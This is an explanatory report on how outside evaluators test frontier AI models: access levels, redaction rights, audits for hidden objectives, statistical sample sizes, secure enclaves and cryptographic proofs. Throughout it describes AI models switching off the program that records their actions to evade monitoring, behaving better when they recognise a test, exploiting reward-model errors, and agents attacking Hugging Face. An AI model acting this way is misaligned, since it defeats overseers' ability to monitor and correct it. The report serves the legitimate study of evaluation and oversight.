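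This is a reasonable way to set access for testing a particular claim. Apollo can read training records to study whether training encouraged subversion, and may not need everyone's messages. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a developer can come much closer to this. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. The lack of standards is also a weak defence, because the evaluators had published their minimum conditions before OpenAI signed. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as voluntary work with credible partners but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment, which seems right. He noticed that OpenAI had linked them to a voluntary accord signed at the White House without mentioning Altman's pledge.

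The dispute over access also concerns publication, because a developer does not have to redact what testers have never seen. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. If Apollo lists the questions it could not assess, readers will know roughly what its assessment left out, but they, and perhaps Apollo itself, will not know whether the missing data would have changed its conclusions.

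### One finding under four contracts

Suppose the three specialists give their confidential model 60 attempts to break into a practice network. It succeeds 12 times without human help. In 5 of those 12 attacks, it first switches off the program that records its actions, so the developer's monitoring system detects nothing. The developer has told the public that its monitoring would catch such an attack. It has a good reason to keep secret how the model switched off the recorder, because others could copy the method. But it also has an incentive to hide the whole finding, because it contradicts what the developer told the public.

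If the contract requires the developer's approval to publish, the developer can block the report. Readers can learn something from a missing report only if they know that a test took place. Suppose that half of 100 such tests go badly for the developer, and that developers approve 45 of the 50 good reports and 10 of the 50 bad ones. Of the 45 tests without a report, 40 went badly, so anyone who knew about a test and saw no report would have strong reason to suspect a bad result. A reader who had never heard of the unpublished tests would see only the 55 published reports, of which 10 are bad, and would think the models much safer than they are. Testers who have to accept an approval right should therefore at least insist on being free to say that they did a test.

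A contract that allows secret redactions may produce something worse than no report. The specialists might publish that 12 of their 60 attempts succeeded, while the developer removes every reference to the recorder and forbids them to say so. Readers who remember the developer's public claim would then wrongly assume that the monitoring system caught all 12 attacks, and the specialists' names would be on the document that misled them. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research accepted such a restriction in a summer 2026 pilot at OpenAI, which received a full 61-page report while the public got a broad summary whose redactions the evaluators could not independently disclose. Secret redactions also harm honest developers, because readers who know that the contract allows them cannot tell whether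 a report is complete. The specialists' best protection would be a right to withhold their names from any text that the redactions have made misleading.

If the specialists may say only that the developer made a major redaction, readers know that something important is missing but not what it concerns. If the specialists have a right like Apollo's to explain how the redaction affects their conclusions, they could write that the developer removed evidence about monitoring and that nobody should treat the report as support for the claim that monitoring works. A careful reader would then stop relying on that claim and probably suspect bad news, but still could not tell whether the developer was keeping a dangerous method from attackers or avoiding embarrassment.

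The right to dispute a removal helps with that question. The specialists could write that they agree with removing the method but object to removing a count, which would not help an attacker. Readers would learn that the developer is holding back a number that three people who have seen it consider harmless. They could ask the developer why, and a developer that expects such questions will probably remove less to begin with. Readers could also learn from a report without a complaint, because the testers were free to object and chose not to.

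How much the public learns from a right to publish depends on whether testers feel able to use it. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR and Redwood investigated. Reuters reports that the two groups changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting. Three specialists hoping to test a developer's next model would have the same worry, whatever their contract allowed them to say.

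## Deciding how much access a test needs

A developer can reasonably refuse testers who ask for access to everything, because no single test requires it. A request for the access needed to test a particular claim is harder to refuse. It also helps the testers recognise when they have too little access to reach a conclusion.

Suppose a developer makes three claims about an unreleased model: it cannot break into a company's network without human help, it has no hidden objective, and its training never rewarded it for switching off the program that records its actions. External testers would need different access to check each claim. In every case, they should worry about false negatives, which are tests that miss a real problem.

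### Whether the model can do something dangerous

A single successful break-in would disprove the claim about networks, and black-box access is enough to observe one. A failed attempt is harder to interpret. The model may be unable to do the task, but it may also have refused, lacked a tool it needed, or recognised the test and deliberately done badly.

The specialists can rule out some of these explanations without seeing inside the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) still call access black-box when the developer supplies a version that does not refuse, or turns off the filters that block dangerous requests. They also allow for a view of the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), which can help testers tell a refusal from a real inability.

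Grey-box access, such as the ability to read the probabilities a model gives to its possible next words, can reveal attacks that nearly succeeded. Suppose a successful attack depends on one unusual command, which the model has a 1 per cent chance of choosing on each attempt. In 60 attempts, testers would have a 55 per cent chance of never seeing the command, but an attacker who could try 300 times would have a 95 per cent chance of getting it at least once. Testers who could read the probabilities might notice the command even if the model never chose it.

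With white-box access, the specialists can fine-tune the model on examples of successful attacks and test it again. They can also search for weaknesses directly instead of guessing at inputs. The argument that audits need this kind of access goes back to a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, which Charnock and colleagues build on.

Even then, a clean result covers only the tools and training that the specialists supplied, and somebody may build a better tool a month later. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has suggested retesting a model when its developer adds new tools or lets customers fine-tune it, and when outside research makes more of its abilities usable.

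### Whether it has a hidden objective

Black-box testers might catch a model acting on a hidden objective, a goal it pursues without revealing it, but they would struggle to rule one out. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a model able to deceive people and recognise tests could appear harmless during testing and behave differently afterwards, and therefore calls for white-box access.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put the rate at 1 to 2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it had the opposite effect. A black-box test would therefore make a model that recognises it look safer than it is.

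Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. Black-box results therefore seem useful for comparing models, but a tester who doesn't know whether they make a particular model look better or worse can't use them to show that it has no hidden objective.

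In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden objective in a language model to see whether testers could discover it. Developers often train models with a reward model, a separate system that scores answers, sometimes wrongly. The researchers first taught their model about a set of invented reward model mistakes, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things its training had never rewarded.

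Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. Between them, the successful teams used hostile prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activations into parts that people can try to interpret.

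*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this result as evidence about access. The result is good evidence that deeper access can help, but it doesn't show which part of that access mattered, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data. The training data also included documents describing the mistakes the model had learned to exploit, and such documents probably wouldn't exist for an objective that arose by accident. Only one team was restricted to questions and answers, so some of the difference may have been luck.

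### Whether training rewarded a bad behaviour

Examining a finished model may not reveal much about how it was trained. If the specialists watch the model switch off its recorder during an attack, they still don't know whether training rewarded it for doing so. They couldn't learn this from the model's output probabilities or final weights either. A team that had never used the model but could read the training records could therefore be better able to check a claim about training than a team with complete white-box access to the finished model.

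Apollo Research calls a study of those records a training-run assessment. Assessors can examine checkpoints from different stages of training, the tasks the model practised on, its attempts, its rewards and the developer's responses to warning signs. The specialists could find out from the checkpoints when the model started switching off the recorder, and from the rewards what it gained by doing so.

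They would first need to word the claim carefully. Suppose successful attacks earned the same reward whether or not the model switched off the recorder. The developer could truthfully say that it gave no extra reward for switching it off. But if doing so made an attack more likely to succeed, attempts in which the model switched off the recorder would still have earned more on average, and training would have encouraged the behaviour without anybody intending it.

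Reviewing the records can also produce false negatives. A large training run involves far more attempts than three people can read, so they rely on a sample or on what the developer's monitors flagged. If the monitors did not flag the behaviour, a search of their alerts will miss it too.

METR's October 2026 proposal for an alignment assessment calls for more than reading records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the proposal as setting out a method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. To run independent experiments, METR would ideally have "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee" studying similar questions has, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

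In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI listed the material covered by the first phase of METR's work there: checkpoints, the model's attempts during training and testing, and monitoring records, all from a single training run. This material is enough to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own monitors missed. The list does not mention the training code or simulation tools. Without them, METR could see that a behaviour became more common, but could not easily repeat part of the training with different rewards to find out why.

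### How much difference access makes

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model, and whether other resources can make up for lacking that access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied the size of the probe and how many of the model's internal layers and responses it could see. They ran each combination 64 times, on three tasks.

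In one task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, a common measure of unfairness. The researchers built 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. Access to a model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. For probes of at least moderate size, having more responses reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

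Another task was to detect whether a developer had cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different question instead of its real answer. The score was the chance that a probe would rate a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Probes given only the models' yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, no matter how many answers they had. The average score rose by 0.08 when probes were also given the number behind each prediction, by 0.06 with the internal layer closest to the output, and by 0.05 with the layer closest to the input.

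The researchers had chosen false answers that looked plausible, and real cheating might be clumsier. Still, the result suggests that black-box testers may be unable to tell whether a developer is passing on the model's real answers, so they would have to trust the developer on something an independent test should let them check.

The task most similar to searching for a hidden objective was detecting lies in four publicly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe given 3,000 conversations but no internal layers scored 0.90, while a probe given one layer and 100 conversations scored 0.92. With one layer and 3,000 conversations, the score rose to 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

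This result could help testers negotiate, because activations from one layer provided almost all the benefit of access to the model's internals on this task. A developer that refuses to hand over its weights might agree to share those activations, which Charnock and colleagues would class as grey-box access.

The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which a model changes its answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, the scores for two of the models were 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the original lies. The researchers could train on labelled examples of lying, but the specialists would have no labelled examples of an undiscovered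 objective. Better methods could do more with the same access, as Goyal and colleagues point out, but finding no lies with a lie detector is weak evidence that a new model is honest.

### Access levels and assurance levels

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI law, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. It doesn't specify what access is appropriate, beyond saying that it may follow best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed an Access Level for each of these three terms.

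| Access Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Matching term in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A release with much greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

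The researchers matched the levels to the Code using their own interpretation, which they expect may change. "Information" includes training data, safeguards and the developer's own test results. The researchers treat testing time as a separate part of access because a team with the weights for two days may achieve less than a team with ordinary access for a month.

The levels give a regulator and a developer a common vocabulary, but they are less useful for deciding what a particular test needs, because they combine access to the model with information about it. To check whether training rewarded a behaviour, the specialists would need comprehensive information and perhaps only black-box access to some checkpoints, a combination that does not fit any of the three levels. The levels also depend mainly on how much a new release has changed, but even a minor update can introduce a hidden objective,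 which testers would have little chance of finding with AL1.

Brundage and colleagues use a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve and how much the auditors had to take on trust. The lowest level, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for the most capable AI systems in general. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company.

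At AAL-4, the auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues think that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Today, even testers with excellent access work from materials that the company gave them, and nobody can reliably prove that those materials are complete. A report from an evaluator with AL3 access could therefore still offer fairly low assurance.

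### Testing a developer's own claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start with a developer's safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. The proposal concerns scheming, meaning subversion by a model pursuing goals it was not supposed to have. Apollo's work at OpenAI applies this design to the four claims described earlier.

The claims being tested determine the access in the first stage of that work. OpenAI says it will provide checkpoints, training data, records of its interventions in training and of behaviour flagged by its monitors, and tools and computing power for independent tests. Apollo would need most of these to check whether training encouraged subversion.

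OpenAI had already accepted much of this approach in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. Claim-based testing appeals to both sides because it limits what the developer has to reveal and defines when the evaluator's job is finished.

The main drawback is that a developer can choose claims that are easy to support. For example, training might often reward carelessness but never subversion, and a report only on subversion would leave readers unaware of the carelessness. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria so that they do not merely confirm an approach the company selected. METR's proposal for a broader search is a useful complement because evaluators can look for the worst things a model might do before anyone has made a claim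 about them.

A sensible contract for the three specialists would include a few precise claims to test and some time for an open search. They could use the claims to justify their requests for access, while an open search might find problems the developer had not thought to rule out.

### Why testing the final version is too late

Outside testers have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. That version is suitable for judging what customers will be able to do, but not what the model may already have done inside the company.

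Developers sometimes use new models internally for months before release, to write code and run experiments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that, long before its release, a misaligned model could run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. It argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

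Many of the risks also depend on the company's practices. Even if the specialists correctly conclude that the final model rarely switches off its recorder, they would still not know whether the company had recorded all its internal uses of the model, or whether anybody had read the alerts. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls and permissions that apply to them, and the alignment of the models. It also recommends that this work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

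The drawback of testing earlier is that an early checkpoint may differ from the model the company releases. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* considers doing most of the testing on "proxy" models, which are available sooner and sufficiently similar to the final one, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to define sufficient similarity. Testers could partly address this by running the full set of tests on an early checkpoint and repeating a smaller set on the final version. If the scores differed substantially, they would know not to rely on the earlier results.

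### How many runs are enough

Suppose the specialists run 300 independent attacks and the model fails every time. Its true success rate could still be above zero, with a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, and the upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of the bound.

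Rarer behaviour takes many more runs to detect. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The specialists would need 2,995 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, and 300 runs would give them only a 26 per cent chance. If customers used the model a million times a day under the same conditions, the behaviour would occur about 1,000 times a day.

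These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the specialists recognise every success. If they miss half of the successes, the upper bound after 300 runs with no recorded success doubles to about 2 per cent. The figures also apply only to conditions like those in the test, so 300 attacks on one practice network reveal little about a network with different defences. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results reveal much beyond a test's specific settings.

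Computers can run thousands of attempts at once, but people need time to check them. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, explains that evaluators must examine everything an agent did, because it may have taken a shortcut to the right result. At 15 minutes each, checking 2,995 attempts would take three people about 31 eight-hour working days. Cost can also be a problem. The paper reports that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to test on a single benchmark, ExploitBench.

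Testers have usually had much less time. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, enough for three people reading at the same speed to check 384 attempts. Even the 20 business days in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard would let them check only 1,920. Apollo's team of six at OpenAI has four months, so it can search more thoroughly.

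Evaluators can use AI to read the transcripts, but that adds another source of error. Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack over six days at OpenAI's offices, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. A person can check any break-in an agent reports, but before relying on an agent's finding that there were none, evaluators have to test how often it misses them, for example by hiding known break-ins among the transcripts.

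Better access can reduce the number of runs a test needs. If the model switches off its recorder only after it has found the controls, the specialists could save its state when it finds them and start every run from there, so that each run tests the decision they want to study. They would also need to estimate how often the model finds the controls on its own, or they would greatly overstate the risk in ordinary use.

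### When access does not produce evidence

Embedded evaluators may see a great deal without being able to establish much. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and discusses how evaluators' new access to companies can produce useful results. The Hugging Face investigators worked inside OpenAI and examined a large volume of records, but they had agreed to limit themselves to seven questions and, as Goyal and colleagues note, could not query the main model involved in the attack. They could study what the agents had done, but could not test whether that model would do the same thing again under slightly different conditions.

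Even when evaluators find good evidence, the public may not see it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information, whereas its main agreement with METR reportedly let it remove only narrow categories. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it described the important removals in general terms.

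Anthropic's reason is plausible, since an account of how a company speeds up its research would interest any rival. But METR also reported that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers have less reason to accept experts' word on evidence when the experts are unsure what it means than when it clearly points one way, and here readers cannot examine most of the evidence themselves.

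When the specialists decide what access each claim needs, they could reduce this problem by also deciding what evidence it needs. They might need thousands of confidential training records to test the claim about the recorder, but an outsider could judge it from a few figures: how many attempts they examined, how often the model switched off the recorder, and the average reward with and without that behaviour. Those figures would reveal little to a competitor. Before anybody knows the figures, the specialists should ask the developer to agree to publish them.

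## Running tests while the developer keeps the model secret

Once testers and a developer have agreed on the access a test needs, they have to decide where the model will run and who can observe the test. The simplest option is to leave the model on the developer's servers and let the testers send it questions. The weights never leave the company, but the developer can read every question.

### Why the test questions need protection too

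Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the problem of mutual privacy, in which each side needs information that the other wants to hide. Developers want to hide weights, training data and methods, which testers may need to interpret a result. Testers want to hide their questions and scoring rules. A developer needs to know that the testers are keeping to the agreed limits and guarding its secrets. The easiest way to find out is to watch the testers work, but this exposes their questions, which the developer doesn't really need.

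A developer that has seen the questions can train the model on them. Suppose the three specialists have built a practice network and the developer sees it a week early. The developer could train the model to fail on any network of that design, and the specialists would then record failures from a model that easily breaks into other networks.

The developer could also leave the model unchanged but handle the specialists' requests differently, for example by sending them to a weaker model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran their emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

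Even an honest developer can spoil a test, because questions stored in its logs may end up in later training data. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private puzzles off the company's servers. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as those that draw on secret knowledge of weapons.

Keeping test methods secret from developers has a drawback, because developers know their own models best. After METR's early test of an Anthropic model, Anthropic said that it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could get much the same benefit by giving testers more information about the model. A compromise also seems possible, in which the specialists show the developer their tools and one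 sample network, take its advice, and keep secret the networks that count towards the result.

There are four main ways to run the test. Testers can send queries remotely or work on the developer's premises. They can also use a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that runs agreed code on data that neither the machine's operator nor the other party can read. Finally, the developer can supply a cryptographic proof, a file that lets anyone check a computation without repeating it.

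| Set-up | Who can see the model | Who can see the questions | Who can see the results | Whom or what outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | Developer; testers see only its outputs | Testers and developer | Testers and developer | The developer, to run the agreed model and not keep the questions |
| Developer's premises | Developer; testers as far as agreed, without taking copies | Testers, and usually the developer | Testers and developer, which may check what leaves | The developer's materials and the testers' account of them |
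| Secure enclave | Developer only | Testers, and a regulator if one takes part | Everyone, but only the agreed result | The maker of the hardware |
| Cryptographic proof | Developer only | Testers and developer | Testers and developer; the public may get only a total | The mathematics and the software |

### Remote queries and the OpenMined demonstration

Remote queries are cheap and quick to arrange. Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store what customers send. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether this promise extends to evaluators. Even if it does, evaluators would have no way to check that the developer kept it.

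Testers can also send code instead of questions. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration in which an outside evaluator searched a private training dataset without reading it. OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds tools for studying data that the owner cannot release. Its partner, the research group EleutherAI, acted as the developer. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real data and used it to write and test a search program. EleutherAI then reviewed the program, ran it on the real dataset, inspected the results and released only a summary.

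The search went through more than 200,000 documents for any about three fairly harmless biological agents, used as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The UK's AI Safety Institute had supplied some of the documents, so the researchers knew which ones the search should find. For the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the search found 79 per cent of the relevant documents, and 79 per cent of those it flagged were relevant. For the respiratory virus RSV, it found 60 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 11 per cent of those it flagged were relevant.

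An evaluator searching a real company's data would not have those percentages. It would know that the search had flagged about 60 documents, but not how many it had missed, and it could not read the flagged documents to find out why they were flagged. OpenMined recommends first measuring a search's accuracy on other data. It also acknowledges that proving to the evaluator that the developer ran the agreed program on the promised data is still future work. The demonstration protected the developer's data well, but the developer saw the whole test and the evaluator had to trust the developer to be honest.

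### Working on the developer's premises

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) wrote in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that on-site testing was the preferred format but was not yet feasible. By autumn 2026, outside evaluators had worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Testers working at the developer's premises can run experiments on the weights without being able to take them away, and can ask an engineer why a tool has stopped working. Tlaie and Farrell recommend combining such physical controls with technical controls and legal agreements, since each can fail. Guards do not stop an attack over the network, and an NDA helps after a leak only if someone can trace the leak.

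The computers still belong to the developer and probably record what people type on them, so the specialists should assume that the developer will see any practice network they load. They could bring several, hold back the most important one until the developer has frozen the checkpoint, and use that one only once. The developer then couldn't train the tested model on it, but could still learn what sort of test to expect next time.

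### An enclave test, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for tests in which the developer and the testers do not trust each other.

1. The testers write the test code and questions and agree on them with a regulator. The developer does not see them. All sides can read the outer program that will run the test inside the enclave.
2. The enclave loads the outer program and creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip signs a message containing the public key and a fingerprint of the program. This is remote attestation, which is unrelated to the company attestations in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.
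3. The developer and the testers check the hardware maker's signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they agreed on. If either check fails, they send nothing.
4. The developer encrypts the weights and the testers encrypt their code and questions, so that only this enclave can unlock them.
5. The enclave unlocks the files and computes a hash of each, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. It then runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which the test code cannot interfere with the outer program.
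6. The enclave releases one overall result, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test. Both go into a public log.

The developer and the tester each share their secrets only after they know which program will receive them. Limiting the output is just as important, because test code with unrestricted output could print the model's weights.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model from Meta, which they compressed to fit the enclave's memory. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Most of the extra cost came from this enclave's inability to use a GPU, since the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. The researchers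 expect that GPUs with built-in enclave features could reduce the cost to about 5 times the normal level.

If the specialists' 60 attempts took 50,000 tokens each, one machine running at the prototype's speed would need 19 days, compared with about 4 hours on the GPU. The bill would be only $174. The model's size is a bigger obstacle than cost, because the most capable models need many GPUs working together, and the enclave features that Schnabl and colleagues considered did not work across more than one GPU.

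Their design lets the enclave compress a large model and certify that the smaller version came from it. But the compressed Llama model answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one. The researchers attribute the gap to compression and a shorter limit on text. A full model might therefore be able to break into a network even if its compressed version fails to.

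Receiving only a single result also makes the specialists' work harder, because they need to read what the model did in its attempts. They and the developer could agree on code that also releases a few randomly chosen transcripts to the specialists alone. The developer would then have to make sure that nobody could hide pieces of the weights in a transcript.

Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. Running the test on hardware from several makers would let readers choose which maker to trust. It would also give a thief more chances to steal the weights, since breaking any one enclave could leak them.

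Bucknall and colleagues describe an earlier enclave demonstration, by Trask and colleagues in 2024, that protected both sides' secrets better than other proposals, but it could run only standard question sets, and the evaluator still learned the model's architecture. Developers also have reasons besides external testing to improve the hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces joint research on protecting its model weights and its users' data. That work concerns ordinary use of its models, but a company that already runs its models on such machines would find it easier to let testers use them.

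### Proving that particular weights gave an answer

A cryptographic proof lets outsiders check test results without trusting a chip. The developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to those weights because different ones would give a different hash. It then runs the model on the test questions and produces a proof that the committed weights gave the stated answer to each question. Anyone with the hash, the question and the answer can check the proof. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, checking it reveals nothing about the weights except that they produced that answer.

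Such checks are possible because catching a wrong calculation is much easier than redoing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check a claimed product Y = WX, a checker can pick a random row of numbers r and compare rY with (rW)X. This takes far less work than the full multiplication, and if Y is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. A zero-knowledge proof applies similar random checks to numbers that the developer has committed to but not revealed.

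*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to build a whole evaluation out of such proofs. A developer can publish the proofs with the model's answers, or keep the answers private and add a proof that they give a certain score. The method was extremely slow. For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters (the learned numbers), proving a single token took 46 minutes, so proving a 100-token answer one token at a time would have taken more than three days.

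Provers have improved greatly since then. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, handled a model with 70 billion by proving only part of the calculation. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved every layer of a model with 32 billion. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, handled Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The times below come from different machines and cover different amounts of work, so they are more useful for showing progress than for ranking the systems.

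| System | Parameters | Time to prove | What the proof covers | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | One token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | One run of the model | Yes |
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds | 5 of the 163 parts of one run | No |
| Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per request, on average | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | Yes |

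Claims about the size of model a proof system can handle need some care. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes a framework for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but timed only separate components. One matrix multiplication took almost 57 hours, and Wang gives no time for the whole model. Most published speeds come from the people who built the systems. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) offers some reassurance, reporting that a re-run of one published prover on a small model reached 89 per cent of the reported speed.

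Proving only part of a calculation saves time but makes cheating hard to catch. Lim and Yong's system always checks the parts that involve the question and the answer, and picks 3 of the other 161 at random. If one of those 161 is false, a single audit has a 1.9 per cent chance of catching it, and it would take 160 audits to have a 95 per cent chance. The testers must also supply the random choice themselves, because a cheating developer that could compute it in advance could search for a version of the false calculation that the audit would miss. On a small model, each try took only 12.5 milliseconds.

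Solberg's proofs cover complete replies, but each one reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

For a confidential model, FlashProve is the most promising of these systems. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds and needs no GPU. Producing one takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, but this is practical for a test. At the reported speed, one GPU could produce proofs for 3,000 short questions in about 8 hours. However, Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve cannot handle texts longer than 1,024 tokens, and an AI agent breaking into a network needs many times that.

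FlashProve also proves the answers of a slightly different model from the one the developer normally runs. Proof systems need exact whole-number arithmetic, but AI companies run their models with rounded decimals, and the rounding can change which token comes next. Solberg notes that the whole-number version's first choice of token differed from the original's 6.8 per cent of the time on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another. If the differences were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout, even at the lower rate. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token. A looser check accepts some mismatches but gives weaker assurance. For now, a developer that wanted exact proofs would have to serve the whole-number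 version to its customers.

These proofs protect the developer's secrets but not the testers' questions, which the developer needs to produce the answers. Bucknall and colleagues make this criticism of South and colleagues' method. If the developer publishes the model's hash before it receives the questions, it cannot train that model on them or answer them with a different one. It could still train its next model on them, so the testers would need new questions to test that one.

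### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

The testers' report covers one set of weights, and customers need to know whether the model they are using has those weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. This would prevent accidental mix-ups, but a developer could still attach the tested version's identifier to a different model.

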